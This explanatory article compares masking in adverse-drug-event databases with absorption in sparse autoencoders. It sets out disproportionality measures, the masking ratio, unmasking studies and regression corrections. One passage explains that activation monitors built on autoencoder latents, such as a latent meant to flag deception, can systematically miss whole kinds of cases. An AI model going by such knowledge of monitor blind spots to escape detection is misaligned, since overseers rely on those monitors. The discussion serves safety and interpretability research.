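# How dominant signals mask rare safety-relevant features in learned decompositions

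## Adverse-event databases and sparse autoencoders

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects and search them for drugs and medical events that appear together more often than expected. Reports about one drug can hide a warning about another. Analysts call this masking and have methods for recovering the hidden warnings. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a language model's internal activity into readable parts, have a failure that looks similar, called absorption. A part that seems to track a concept fails to activate on some cases because a more specific part activates instead. Can the methods that recover hidden drug warnings also recover the cases that a safety monitor built on an autoencoder misses?

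No published study appears to have tried it, so an answer has to come from comparing the two mechanisms, which requires some background in both fields.

### Reports without a denominator

Health professionals, patients and others file spontaneous reports when they suspect that a medicine harmed a patient. Regulators and drug companies collect these reports. Each one lists the drugs the patient took and the events that followed, usually coded in a standard medical vocabulary.

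Adverse-event databases are large. The World Health Organization's global database held over 40 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2024, according to the profile *VigiBase* (2026). EudraVigilance, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs for the European Union, held nearly 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began replacing FAERS, the database behind many published studies, with a system called AEMS. Until then, the FDA had processed about 6 million reports a year across everything it regulates, including cosmetics and animal food.

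These databases don't record how many people took each drug, because someone who took a drug and felt fine has nothing to report. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) explains that even when people do fall ill, only a fraction of cases reach a database, and that this fraction varies with how severe the event is, how new the drug is and how much press the drug and event have had together. Forty reports of liver injury could come from four thousand users or four million. The FDA therefore warns that nobody can use its reports to estimate how often an event occurs.

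### Measuring disproportionality

Without the number of users as a denominator, analysts compare reports with other reports. If 4% of the reports on one drug mention an event, but only 2% of the reports on all other drugs do, the drug-event pair looks unusual regardless of how many people take the drug. Disproportionality is the general term for how much more often a drug and an event appear together than expected from the rest of the database.

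The analysis starts with a two-by-two table. This example uses invented numbers for a drug X and an event Y in a database of 100,000 reports.

| | Event Y | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,960 | d = 97,040 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | N = 100,000 |

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for the four measures calculated from this table.

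The relative reporting ratio divides the observed count by the expected count. If the drug and event were unrelated, event Y would make up 2% of drug X's reports, the same share as in the whole database. The expected count is therefore (a + b)(a + c)/N = 1,000 × 2,000/100,000 = 20. The observed count is 40, so the ratio is 2.

The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, here log₂ 2 = 1. An IC of zero means the pair appears exactly as often as expected, and each additional unit doubles the ratio.

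The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of drug X's reports by its share of all other reports: [a/(a + b)]/[c/(c + d)] = 0.0400/0.0198 = 2.02. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, applied it to the British reporting database, the Yellow Card scheme.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of proportions. Here it is ad/bc = (40 × 97,040)/(960 × 1,960) = 2.06. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (Rothman, Lanes and Sacks, 2004) argues for preferring the ROR.

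The ratios nearly agree because drug X accounts for a small part of the database and event Y is uncommon. Both also depend on cell c, the reports of the event with other drugs. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) states the underlying assumption that the comparison reports cover a diverse selection of products, most of which have no association with the event. The 2% in the second row reflects the event's background reporting rate only if this assumption holds. Masking occurs when the assumption fails badly enough.

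### From a ratio to a flag

A ratio of 2 could still be due to chance, particularly when the counts are small. For example, a pair with only two reports has a relative reporting ratio of 20 if the expected count is 0.1. Analysts deal with this partly by requiring a minimum number of reports and partly by using the lower end of an interval instead of the estimate.

For the ROR the interval comes from the standard error of its logarithm, √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), which is 0.163 in the example and gives a 95% interval from 1.50 to 2.84. For the IC, analysts usually add shrinkage, an adjustment that pulls estimates from small counts towards zero. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs in FAERS, used a common version that adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count and then subtracts a margin:

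IC₀₂₅ = log₂[(observed + 0.5)/(expected + 0.5)] − 3.3(observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(observed + 0.5)^(−3/2)

This lower bound is 0.46 for drug X and −0.53 for the pair with two reports. Because the second bound is below zero, that pair's ratio of 20 does not count as a signal without more reports.

A pair that passes the set threshold is a signal of disproportionate reporting (SDR). These are the usual rules:

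| Measure | Usual rule for an SDR | Drug X and event Y |
|---|---|---|
| ROR | Lower 95% bound above 1, and at least 3 reports (sometimes 5) | 1.50, 40 reports: SDR |
| PRR | PRR of at least 2, chi-square of at least 4, and at least 3 reports | 2.02, 19.6, 40 reports: SDR |
| IC | IC₀₂₅ above 0 | 0.46: SDR |
| EBGM | Lower bound (EB05) of at least 2 | Needs the whole database |

The last row is the empirical Bayes geometric mean, a shrunken relative reporting ratio that analysts fit to all drug-event pairs at once. The PRR also has an alternative rule, which is the same as the ROR's.

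*Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016) reported that changing the thresholds affected performance far more than switching between these measures. The paper also tested the ROR rule against side effects already listed in official product information. With a minimum of three reports, the rule caught 40.6% of the known reactions, and 11.0% of the pairs it flagged were known reactions. With a minimum of five, the figures were 35.6% and 15.3%. Some apparent false alarms may be real reactions not yet listed, and EMA advises using such figures to compare methods on one database, not as fixed properties of a method. Still, the rule is coarse, and masking is only one of several possible reasons it missed about six in ten known reactions even at the more sensitive setting.

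### Why an SDR is not evidence of cause

The arithmetic does not separate a drug's effect from anything else that brings a drug and an event together in the reports. Fusaroli and colleagues give an example from VigiBase, where growth retardation appears in 36 reports on polio vaccine against 11 expected. The excess is due to age, since small children get polio vaccine and are also the people in whom doctors diagnose growth retardation. Among children between 28 days and 2 years old, the count is 34 against 31 expected; between 2 and 11 years, it is 0 against 33.

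Other medicines that patients take can also make a drug falsely appear linked to a reaction. Cough appears with hydrochlorothiazide, a blood-pressure drug, in 512 reports, compared with 455 expected. Many of those patients also took ACE inhibitors, which are known to cause cough. When Fusaroli and colleagues excluded every report that mentioned an ACE inhibitor, the count fell to 322, compared with 331 expected. Removing one drug's reports can therefore change whether another drug appears linked to a reaction.

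The absence of an SDR also proves little about whether a drug causes a reaction. Montelukast, an asthma drug, has no disproportionate reporting of photosensitivity (31 reports against 37 expected), yet reviewers at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre identified a signal in 2009 from 16 well-documented cases. In two of them, the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when the patient resumed it.

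For these reasons Cutroneo and colleagues distinguish the SDR, a numerical output, from a signal in the full sense, which is information that suggests a possible causal link and is strong enough to justify checking. This checking takes many people. In 2025 EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, drawn from database screening and other sources such as the medical literature. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 27 of them from national authorities, and 26 of the 60 led to a recommendation to change the product information.

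### Activations, features and superposition

The second half of the comparison concerns the inside of a language model. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes for every token a long list of numbers called an activation, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

Work on autoencoders generally assumes that each concept the model represents has its own direction in this space. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, and call the concept, idealised as a direction, a feature. An activation x is then roughly a sum of the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present:

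x ≈ m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

where each v is a direction of length 1 and each m a strength, zero for most features at any given token. The token "dog" might carry directions for "animal", for "noun" and for "starts with D".

If all the directions were perpendicular, the dot product of x with v₁ would give the first feature's strength, m₁, exactly. But a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and models seem to represent far more concepts than that. They can do so by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This overlap makes features interfere with each other. If the dot product of v₁ and v₂ is 0.1 and the second feature is present at strength 5, then the dot product of x with v₁ is 0.5 even when the first feature is absent. Interference stays tolerable because few features are active at once. Superposition also makes individual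 neurons hard to interpret, because one neuron helps represent many concepts.

### The autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate features from their sum. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, set out the standard form, which has two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder first turns the activation x into a list f of latent values. Each latent has a row in the matrix W_enc that detects a pattern, and the function σ (typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) switches the latent off when the match is poor. The decoder then reconstructs the activation as x̂. Each latent has a direction, its column in W_dec, which the decoder scales by the latent's value and adds to x̂. The b terms are constant offsets.

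A latent's encoder row determines when it fires, and its decoder column determines what it contributes when it does. The equations don't require the two to correspond to the same concept.

Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small, usually of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, often called the L1 penalty, which adds up the values of all active latents and is weighted by λ. Some designs drop the penalty and instead allow only a fixed number of latents to be non-zero. Either way, the SAE has many latents but must use few of them on any one token. One of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues studied, from a set that Google DeepMind trained on its small model Gemma-2-2B, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 (the number active at a time) of about 59.

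The SAE's loss uses no labels. The hope is that the sparsest accurate description of an activation is also the one in terms of the model's own features, and under favorable conditions it is. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four orthogonal features that occurred independently, and trained an SAE with four latents on them. It recovered all four features perfectly, one per latent, but real concepts are seldom independent.

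### Probes, precision, recall and monitors

Checking whether a latent tracks a concept requires a separate estimate of where the concept is present, which a probe can provide. A probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one concept. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of x and classifies the concept as present when the sum passes a cutoff. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labels and detects only the concept it was trained for. A k-sparse probe uses at most k latents (or neurons) as inputs.

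A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of true cases that it catches. If 100 tokens in a text carry the concept and a latent fires on 90 tokens, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 80/90, or 89%, and its recall is 80%. Drug-safety analysts call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value", so Candore's 40.6% is a recall and the 11.0% is a precision.

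A recall of 80% doesn't show which 20 of every 100 cases the detector missed. They may be borderline cases scattered at random, or they may be all the cases of one identifiable kind. If they are all of one kind, the detector has a recall gap, and its recall on that kind of case is zero despite the overall 80%.

Chanin and colleagues compared latents with probes on identifying the first letter of a word, a task with unambiguous answers. For each letter, they trained a probe and then picked the latent whose encoder row was closest to it in direction. No SAE in the Gemma set matched the probes on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Latents in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have high recall and low precision. Those in SAEs with a low L0 tended to show the reverse, much as a stricter SDR threshold raises precision but misses more reactions.

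A monitor is a detector that reads a model's activations while the model is in use and flags concerning behaviour for someone to review. It can use a probe, or one or more SAE latents that seem to track the behaviour. Chanin and colleagues see a particular danger in using latents, because a latent for deception, for example, is a useful safeguard only if it fires on all forms of deception.

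## Masking: how one drug's reports hide another drug's signal

When Fusaroli and colleagues excluded ACE-inhibitor reports, the apparent link between hydrochlorothiazide and cough disappeared because the observed count fell further than the expected count. In other cases, removing a drug's reports lowers the expected count much more than the observed count, and a new SDR appears.

Such a removal uncovers masking, in which other reports hide one drug's SDR by raising the expected count. The drug may have as many worrying reports as ever, but they no longer stand out because the event has become so common elsewhere in the database. The extra reports often result from litigation, regulatory action or publicity about a different drug. Some papers call this cloaking or competition bias. Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017), in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*, credit Evans's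 2001 study with the first description.

### What masking is not

Confounding can also hide an SDR. VigiBase has 59 reports of breast cancer with finasteride, a drug taken mainly by men, against 47 expected, which is too small an excess to count as an SDR. Among men alone, Fusaroli and colleagues found 47 reports against 1 expected. The first expected count was far too high because the comparison reports include many women, who get breast cancer much more often. No single drug is responsible for this, so deleting one drug's reports would not fix it, but comparing men with men does.

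Notoriety bias is extra reporting of a drug-event pair because people have heard that the drug causes the event. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report of autism with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent study had claimed a link, it received 42, compared with an expected 0.4. Notoriety bias inflates the disproportionality of the publicized pair. If there are enough extra reports, they also raise the expected count of that event for every other drug, so notoriety bias often causes masking.

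Background dilution is the reverse of masking, and the same formula describes both. When a large number of reports involve neither the drug nor the event, the event becomes rarer in the database as a whole. This lowers the expected count and raises the drug's disproportionality, even though the drug's own reports have not changed.

### The masking ratio

Suppose drug A appears in D reports, a of which mention the event. The whole database has N reports, E of which mention the event. Drug A's relative reporting ratio is

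R = (a/D) / (E/N)

Now delete every report on another drug, B. Let M be the number of reports on drug B and m the number of those that mention the event. If no report names both drugs, a and D stay the same and only the background changes:

R′ = (a/D) / [(E − m)/(N − M)]

The masking ratio is the value after removal divided by the value before. The a and D cancel:

masking ratio = R′/R = (1 − M/N) / (1 − m/E)

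The ratio is the share of all reports that don't mention drug B, divided by the share of the event's reports that don't mention drug B. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *A conceptual approach to the masking effect of measures of disproportionality* and checked it in simulations.

Wang, Hochberg and colleagues (2010), in *An Experimental Investigation of Masking*, give an invented example that shows how it works.

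| | Reports of the event | All reports | Event's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 500 | 20,500 | 2.44% |
| Drug B | 2,500 | 22,500 | 11.11% |
| Whole database | 13,000 | 1,053,000 | 1.23% |
| Database without drug B | 10,500 | 1,030,500 | 1.02% |

With drug B in the database, drug A's ratio is 2.44/1.23, or 1.98, just short of the usual threshold of 2. Without drug B, the ratio is 2.39, and drug A has an SDR. Drug B accounts for 2.1% of all reports and 19.2% of the event's reports, so the formula gives a masking ratio of 0.979/0.808, or 1.21. Multiplying 1.98 by 1.21 gives the 2.39 found without drug B, within rounding error.

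The masking ratio exceeds 1 only when drug B's share of the event's reports is larger than its share of all reports, meaning drug B is itself disproportionately reported with the event. In the example, drug B's own disproportionality ratio is 9. Even a drug with millions of reports masks nothing if the event is no more common among them than elsewhere. In background dilution, the event is less common among the drug's reports than elsewhere, so the masking ratio falls below 1 and removing those reports lowers every other drug's disproportionality.

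The formula has no term for drug A, so removing drug B multiplies every other drug's ratio for that event by the same number. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this on real data. It covers reports to the FDA of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, at sites other than the jaw. Two groups of drugs dominated the cases: osteoporosis drugs known for damaging the jaw, whose reports often leave out the site, and HIV drugs that were the subject of mass litigation. Together these drugs appeared in 1.9% of all reports and 58% of the osteonecrosis cases, which gives a masking ratio of 2.34. When Qi and colleagues removed them, the odds ratios of the drugs on their shortlist rose by a median factor of 2.35 (range 2.23 to 2.96), and the ranking of those drugs did not change. They used the ROR, but for an event this rare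 it behaves almost exactly like the relative reporting ratio.

The same study shows how far masking can lower the ratios of unrelated drugs. Qi and colleagues picked 34 drugs with no plausible link to osteonecrosis, such as antihistamines and statins. All 34 had an ROR below 1, with a median of 0.16, but this is not evidence that they protect bones. Removing the two dominant groups raised the median to 0.38, and removing glucocorticoids, an established cause, raised it to 0.44. Qi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap below 1 to masking by other drugs. Confounding could also explain some of it, since many osteonecrosis reports come from people with cancer, transplants or sickle-cell disease, who differ a good deal from the typical antihistamine user.

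For the PRR, the formula has the same form but excludes drug A's reports from both shares. The ROR version also replaces drug B's share of all reports with its share of reports without the event. These changes make little difference when drug A is a small part of the database.

When some reports name both drugs, deleting drug B's reports also deletes some of drug A's, which lowers drug A's observed count as well as its expected count. An analyst can assign the shared reports to drug A and keep them, or delete them with the rest. Maignen and colleagues found that this choice significantly changes the result.

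### Why the effect starts small and becomes steep

Most maskers account for a tiny fraction of the reports in the database, so the numerator of the formula is close to 1 and the masking ratio is roughly 1/(1 − x), where x is the masker's share of the event's reports.

| Masker's share of the event's reports | Approximate masking ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 70% | 3.33 |
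| 80% | 5.00 |
| 90% | 10.00 |

The masking ratio rises by only 0.14 when the masking drug's share of the event's reports grows from 10% to 20%, but by 5 when that share grows from 80% to 90%. Only the other drugs' reports are left for estimating the event's normal frequency, and halving their share doubles the ratio. Their share falls from 90% to 80% in the first case, but it halves from 20% to 10% in the second.

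Maignen and colleagues call the range from about 10% to 70% a "buffering zone", in which masking does not grow much. The term fits the curve's shape but could mislead someone who works with thresholds, because at 50% the masking ratio is already 2, which is enough to hide the signal of any drug whose true ratio lies between 2 and 4.

Many databases flag pairs on the lower end of a confidence interval, and Maignen and colleagues worked out the masking ratio for that bound:

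masking ratio of the lower bound = masking ratio × exp[1.96 × (se − se′)]

Here se and se′ are the standard errors of the logarithm of the measure before and after removal. Deleting reports makes the background less certain, so se′ is larger than se and the lower bound rises by less than the estimate does. The difference is negligible when there are many reports but large when there are few. In one of their examples, an event has 20 reports in all, 3 of them with drug A and 16 with the masker. Removing the masker leaves only one report of the event in the background, and it multiplies the PRR by 16.9 but its lower bound by only 6.0. At least for rare events, then, the unmasked estimate is least reliable on the steepest part of the curve.

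### Venlafaxine and the statins

The clearest real case comes from Fusaroli and colleagues. Rhabdomyolysis is a breakdown of muscle tissue that can damage the kidneys, and statins, the widely used cholesterol drugs, are an established cause of it. The FDA approved the antidepressant venlafaxine in 1993, but an ordinary analysis of VigiBase does not show a disproportionality between venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis until 2010.

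Fusaroli and colleagues then removed the reports that listed a statin together with rhabdomyolysis and repeated the analysis year by year. The disproportionality appeared in 2003, seven years earlier than in the ordinary analysis. The ordinary analysis for 2003 had 15 reports against 23 expected. After the removal, it had 14 against 6. The IC formula in the previous section gives a lower bound of about 0.25 for 14 against 6, so the pair narrowly passes the threshold.

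A fall in the expected count from 23 to 6 implies that statins accounted for about three-quarters of all rhabdomyolysis reports at the time, which is on the steep part of the curve. By the end of 2024, their share was 43%. Removing the statin reports still raised venlafaxine's observed-to-expected ratio from 3.9 to 7.1, but the SDR was visible either way, so masking had only delayed it. Fusaroli and colleagues suggest that the masking weakened because people report known reactions less over time and because public attention faded after cerivastatin, one of the statins, left the market.

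The analysis is retrospective, and Fusaroli and colleagues knew which drugs to remove, but analysts in 2003 could have guessed them too. Cerivastatin's withdrawal two years earlier was a well-known safety alert. *Impact of safety alerts on measures of disproportionality in spontaneous reporting databases* (Pariente, Gregoire and colleagues, 2007) later used it as one of four test cases for notoriety bias. Screening a whole database is harder because the analyst doesn't know in advance where to look.

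### How much removal recovers

Wang and colleagues looked for masking in FDA reports from 2001 through 2005. They calculated disproportionality for every drug in the database for 63 chosen events and found 8,719 signals of disproportionate reporting (SDRs). They then removed drugs and counted the SDRs again. To be removed, a drug had to have a reporting ratio above 1 for the event and a count among the least likely to arise by chance. Some of the removal rules also depended on whether drugs belonged to the same class.

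Depending on the rule, removal revealed 38 to 156 new SDRs, an increase of 0.43% to 1.8%. It also eliminated a significant number of the original SDRs. Wang and colleagues could check some of the new SDRs because an earlier study had graded the evidence for 29 of the drugs. None of those SDRs had strong external evidence of a causal link. Two had evidence of a possible link, and most of the others either had no support or concerned a reaction already on the product's original label.

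The selection rules partly explain why these results look discouraging for unmasking. On a limited part of the data, Wang and colleagues dropped the rules and tried removing every drug and drug group in turn, which revealed up to ten times as many SDRs. They considered this impractical on the computers of the time, except for specific events, and the higher count does not show how many of the extra SDRs were real.

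Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the extent and impact of the masking effect of disproportionality analyses*, used the masking ratio to choose which drug to remove. They examined almost 50,000 drug-event pairs in EudraVigilance and Pfizer's own database, for events that matter to public health. Important masking was rare, at 0.003% of pairs, and in EudraVigilance it mostly affected events with few reports. About 60% of pairs in EudraVigilance and 84% in Pfizer's database had a masker with a ratio above 1, but even a ratio of 1.001 counts, and almost every event has some drug that is reported with it more than average.

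Even so, removing the strongest masker revealed 974 SDRs in EudraVigilance, some of them true signals. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.003% figure unless most of the 974 came from mild masking, because 0.003% of 50,000 pairs is only one or two pairs, or about 150 if the figure was meant as a proportion. A small masking ratio is enough to hide an SDR when the pair lies just below the threshold. The study therefore supports the claim that important masking is rare, but not the claim that masking hides few SDRs.

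Maignen and colleagues' 2017 simulations gave larger effects. Across about two million artificial tables, removing the masker increased the number of SDRs by 8.5% under the PRR rule and by 6.6% under a rule based on its lower bound. About a fifth of the pairs that had not been SDRs had masking ratios above 1.5. But the tables came from a grid of chosen values, including extreme combinations that rarely occur in practice, so they are better for checking the formula than for estimating how common masking is.

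*Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (Juhlin, Ye and colleagues, 2013) describes an algorithm that finds influential outliers, drug-event pairs with reporting rates so extreme that they distort other results. The algorithm removes these pairs and runs a second analysis in parallel with the original. The original analysis still shows any signal of disproportionate reporting (SDR) that the removal would destroy.

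The algorithm also checks whether one heavily reported event masks a drug's other events. The relative reporting ratio treats drugs and events symmetrically, so the same formula applies with their roles swapped. If half of a drug's reports concern headache, and headache is rare elsewhere, removing the headache reports roughly doubles the drug's ratio for everything else. Fusaroli and colleagues raise the possibility that the many psychiatric reports for montelukast, the asthma drug with no SDR for photosensitivity, may mask its other reactions in a diffuse way that is hard to detect.

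Juhlin and colleagues ran the algorithm on VigiBase and on a regional database from Shanghai. The number of SDRs rose by 3% overall, but for some critical events, including heart attack, rhabdomyolysis and low blood sugar, it rose by 25% to 50%, and SDRs appeared one to two years earlier. The rate of spurious SDRs from the second analysis stayed at 1%. In VigiBase, 27% of event terms had an influential outlier, but only 5% of drugs did. In the Shanghai database, the figures were 2% and 3%.

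Juhlin and colleagues call masking a local phenomenon, which is the best reading of all three removal studies. The average masking effect over a whole database is small because most events have no dominant drug, so it is a poor guide to the events that do. The two less favourable studies are also not fully independent, because Manfred Hauben, then at Pfizer, worked on both.

### What the vaccine reports show

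COVID-19 vaccination provided something close to a natural experiment. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection* (Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres, 2023) found that reports naming only COVID-19 vaccines made up 49.2% of all reports VigiBase received in 2021. The FDA's drug database is a useful control because it received almost no such reports, as the United States collects vaccine reports separately.

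The researchers calculated PRRs for 919 common events, with and without the vaccine-only reports. For the 25 events whose reporting had risen most, adding the vaccine-only reports reduced the number of SDRs by 32.4% on average across the combined databases. The average reduction was 40% in VigiBase alone, and no SDRs were lost in the FDA database.

The masking ratio did not predict well how many SDRs were lost. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, had the highest average ratio, at 3.8, and removing the vaccine reports increased its SDRs from 264 to 288. Headache had an average ratio of only 1.3, yet its SDRs rose from 221 to 387, presumably because far more drugs were close to the threshold for headache than for Guillain-Barré syndrome.

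Most of the 919 events were not typical of the vaccines, and for these, including the vaccine reports slightly increased the number of SDRs instead of reducing it. Compared with the period before the pandemic, the median event had 11.3% more SDRs with the vaccine reports and 7.7% more without them. This is as expected from background dilution, since the vaccine reports increased the total number of reports but added few of these events, which made other drugs look more disproportionate.

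Dodd, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection*, had already found this pattern in children's reports in EudraVigilance. They calculated RORs with and without vaccine reports for a reference set of drug-event pairs, some with a known link and some without. As they had reason to expect, removing vaccine reports raised the RORs of known reactions for events that often follow vaccination. For most other events, it lowered the RORs of both real reactions and unrelated pairs, especially in infants.

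Removing vaccine reports can weaken other drugs' signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vaccines account for 60% of infants' reports but only 10% of the reports of a particular event. Removing them gives a masking ratio of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, so every other drug's disproportionality for that event falls by more than half. Dodd and colleagues therefore recommend analysing age groups separately and removing vaccines only when the reaction is typical of vaccines in that age group.

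### Routine or targeted unmasking

The argument for always unmasking the whole database is that analysts cannot know in advance which SDRs are missing. A computer can calculate all the masking ratios because the calculation requires no medical judgement. Rarely reported events seem to be the most vulnerable to masking. They are often serious, and even a year's warning could spare patients harm.

Fusafungine, an antibiotic used in nose and throat sprays, is the best single example of a masked signal. Maignen and colleagues report that unmasking EudraVigilance data revealed a signal of disproportionate reporting for it five years before regulators acted on the risk and the sprays lost their authorisation in the European Union. The masking ratio was only 1.04, so an analyst looking for obvious imbalances would have ignored the masker. The regulatory review began in a more ordinary way. According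 to the Bulgarian Drug Agency's *Start of review of nasal and mouth sprays containing fusafungine*, the Italian medicines agency requested it after reports of serious allergic reactions had become more frequent.

However, removing a masker multiplies every other drug's ratio for the event by nearly the same factor, so it has almost the same effect as lowering the threshold for that event. With a threshold of 2 and a masking ratio of 1.04, only pairs with a ratio between 1.92 and 2 gain an SDR, so a threshold of 1.92 would also have flagged fusafungine. Unmasking is worthwhile only if it finds more real reactions than a slightly lower threshold that produces the same number of alarms. It is much more likely to do so when the masking ratio is 2 or 3 for one event and close to 1 for the rest, because no single threshold works for all of them.

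Unmasking acts like a lower threshold, so its main drawback is false positives. When Qi and colleagues removed the two dominant groups from the osteonecrosis data, 43 more drug names met all four of their criteria for a signal. They report that 84% of these were drugs for patients whose cancer, blood disorder or glucocorticoid treatment is the more plausible cause. Unmasking removed the distortion from the dominant drugs but not the confounding, so confounded pairs crossed the threshold along with any real signals, and someone has to read the reports to tell them apart.

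Removal can also lose SDRs. Some losses are welcome, as in the osteonecrosis study, where vitamin D3 lost its signal because its cases came from reports that also named an osteoporosis drug. But deleting shared reports can also remove evidence of a real reaction, and removing a drug with few reports of an event lowers the ratios of all the others, as happened with vaccines in children. Juhlin and colleagues' parallel analysis prevents outright losses, but it gives every pair a second chance to pass by luck. Fusaroli and colleagues warn that running several versions of an analysis in parallel requires a correction for this.

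The most serious objection may be that analysts are free to choose what to remove. They can remove one drug or its whole class, and all of the drug's reports or only those that mention the event, then look for the next masker and repeat the process. Maignen and colleagues concede that their own algorithm can run "ad libitum to fulfil pre-specified expectations". Someone who wants a particular SDR, perhaps for a lawsuit or a publication, has a good chance of finding a removal that produces it. Maignen and colleagues recommend removing the strongest masker and judging the exercise by how many of the revealed SDRs survive clinical review, but they could not recommend a masking ratio above which masking matters.

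Clinical reviewers would have to be blinded to which SDRs appeared only after unmasking, because knowing this may make them judge those SDRs more harshly or more generously. Maignen and colleagues say that no prospective study has systematically measured how many true and false signals unmasking reveals. Without such a study, the time gained in retrospective cases such as venlafaxine is an upper estimate of what a working safety department could expect, because the researchers already knew which cases to look at.

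Computation is a smaller but nontrivial obstacle. The strongest masker for an event is usually the drug with the most reports of that event, which is easy to look up. But the exact ratios for the PRR and ROR depend on both drugs and the event, and the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of drug-event pairs.

Wang and colleagues concluded that routine unmasking of large regulatory databases was not justified, and that analysts should use it where prior knowledge or an obvious imbalance points to a masker. PROTECT, a European research consortium, later advised using an unmasking algorithm where masking is a concern or substantial, though Maignen and colleagues note that it left the decision to each organisation. The present evidence favours targeted unmasking, but analysts can still search for dominant drugs routinely. Listing the events for which one drug accounts for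 more than, say, half of the reports takes little work. Such a list would have included statins in 2003, but it would have missed fusafungine's masker.

Recent studies use removal in this limited way, to check a specific result. For example, *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, on a pair of blood-cancer drugs, found that some reactions appeared less often than expected and examined whether masking was the reason. The researchers first repeated the analysis without reports of infections, which might have crowded out other events, and then without reports on related immune therapies, which might have raised the expected counts. Subgroup comparisons and regression are ways to correct the expected count without removing reports.

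## Correcting for masking without deleting reports

Deleting a masker's reports discards data, and the analyst must decide which reports to delete and what to do with those that name both the masker and the drug being studied. A regression model uses every report to estimate each drug's contribution. Analysts can also split the database into groups, compare a drug with a narrower set of other drugs, or use drugs with no link to the event to measure how far masking has lowered ratios across drugs.

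### Regression on all drugs at once

An ordinary disproportionality analysis takes one drug at a time and reduces the database to four counts. Regression works on the individual reports. For a given event, each report has an outcome y, which is 1 if the report mentions the event and 0 otherwise. It also has an indicator x for every drug in the database, which is 1 if the report names that drug. A logistic regression models the log-odds of the event:

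log[P(y = 1)/P(y = 0)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

The constant β₀ is the background log-odds that a report mentions the event when none of its drugs is associated with the event. Each drug's coefficient is the amount that naming the drug adds to the log-odds, given the other drugs on the report, and its exponential is an odds ratio.

Wang and colleagues' invented example from the previous section shows why regression undoes masking. Among reports that involve neither drug A nor drug B, 10,000 mention the event and 1,000,000 do not, so the background odds are 0.01. Drug A's odds are 500/20,000, or 0.025, and drug B's are 2,500/20,000, or 0.125. The ordinary ROR compares drug A with everything else, including drug B, and is 2.04. In a regression, drug B has its own coefficient, with an odds ratio of 12.5, so its reports no longer raise the background odds. Drug A's odds ratio is then 2.5,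 the same as if drug B's reports had been deleted.

Regression has an advantage over deletion when some reports list both drugs. It can compare drug B's reports that also list drug A with those that don't, so the shared reports count as evidence about both. But if two drugs almost always appear together, no model can separate their effects.

National databases contain thousands of drugs, most of them rarely reported, and an ordinary regression on all of them can run into numerical problems. Analysts therefore usually use the lasso, which chooses the coefficients that maximise

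log-likelihood − λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + |β₃| + …)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the reports. The second term is the same kind of L1 penalty that many SAEs apply to their latents. It sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the method flags the drugs whose coefficients stay positive.

The formula also determines what happens to rarely reported drugs. A coefficient moves away from zero only if this improves the fit faster than it increases the penalty. At zero, the rate of improvement equals the number of reports of the event with that drug minus the number that the rest of the model predicts. The lasso therefore flags a drug only if

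observed − expected > λ

A disproportionality threshold applies to the ratio of observed to expected reports, but the lasso's threshold, λ, applies to their difference. Suppose λ is 20. A common drug with 1,100 reports of the event against 1,000 expected has an excess of 100, so the lasso flags it even though its ratio is only 1.1. A rare drug with 12 reports against 2 expected has a ratio of 6 but an excess of only 10, so its coefficient is zero.

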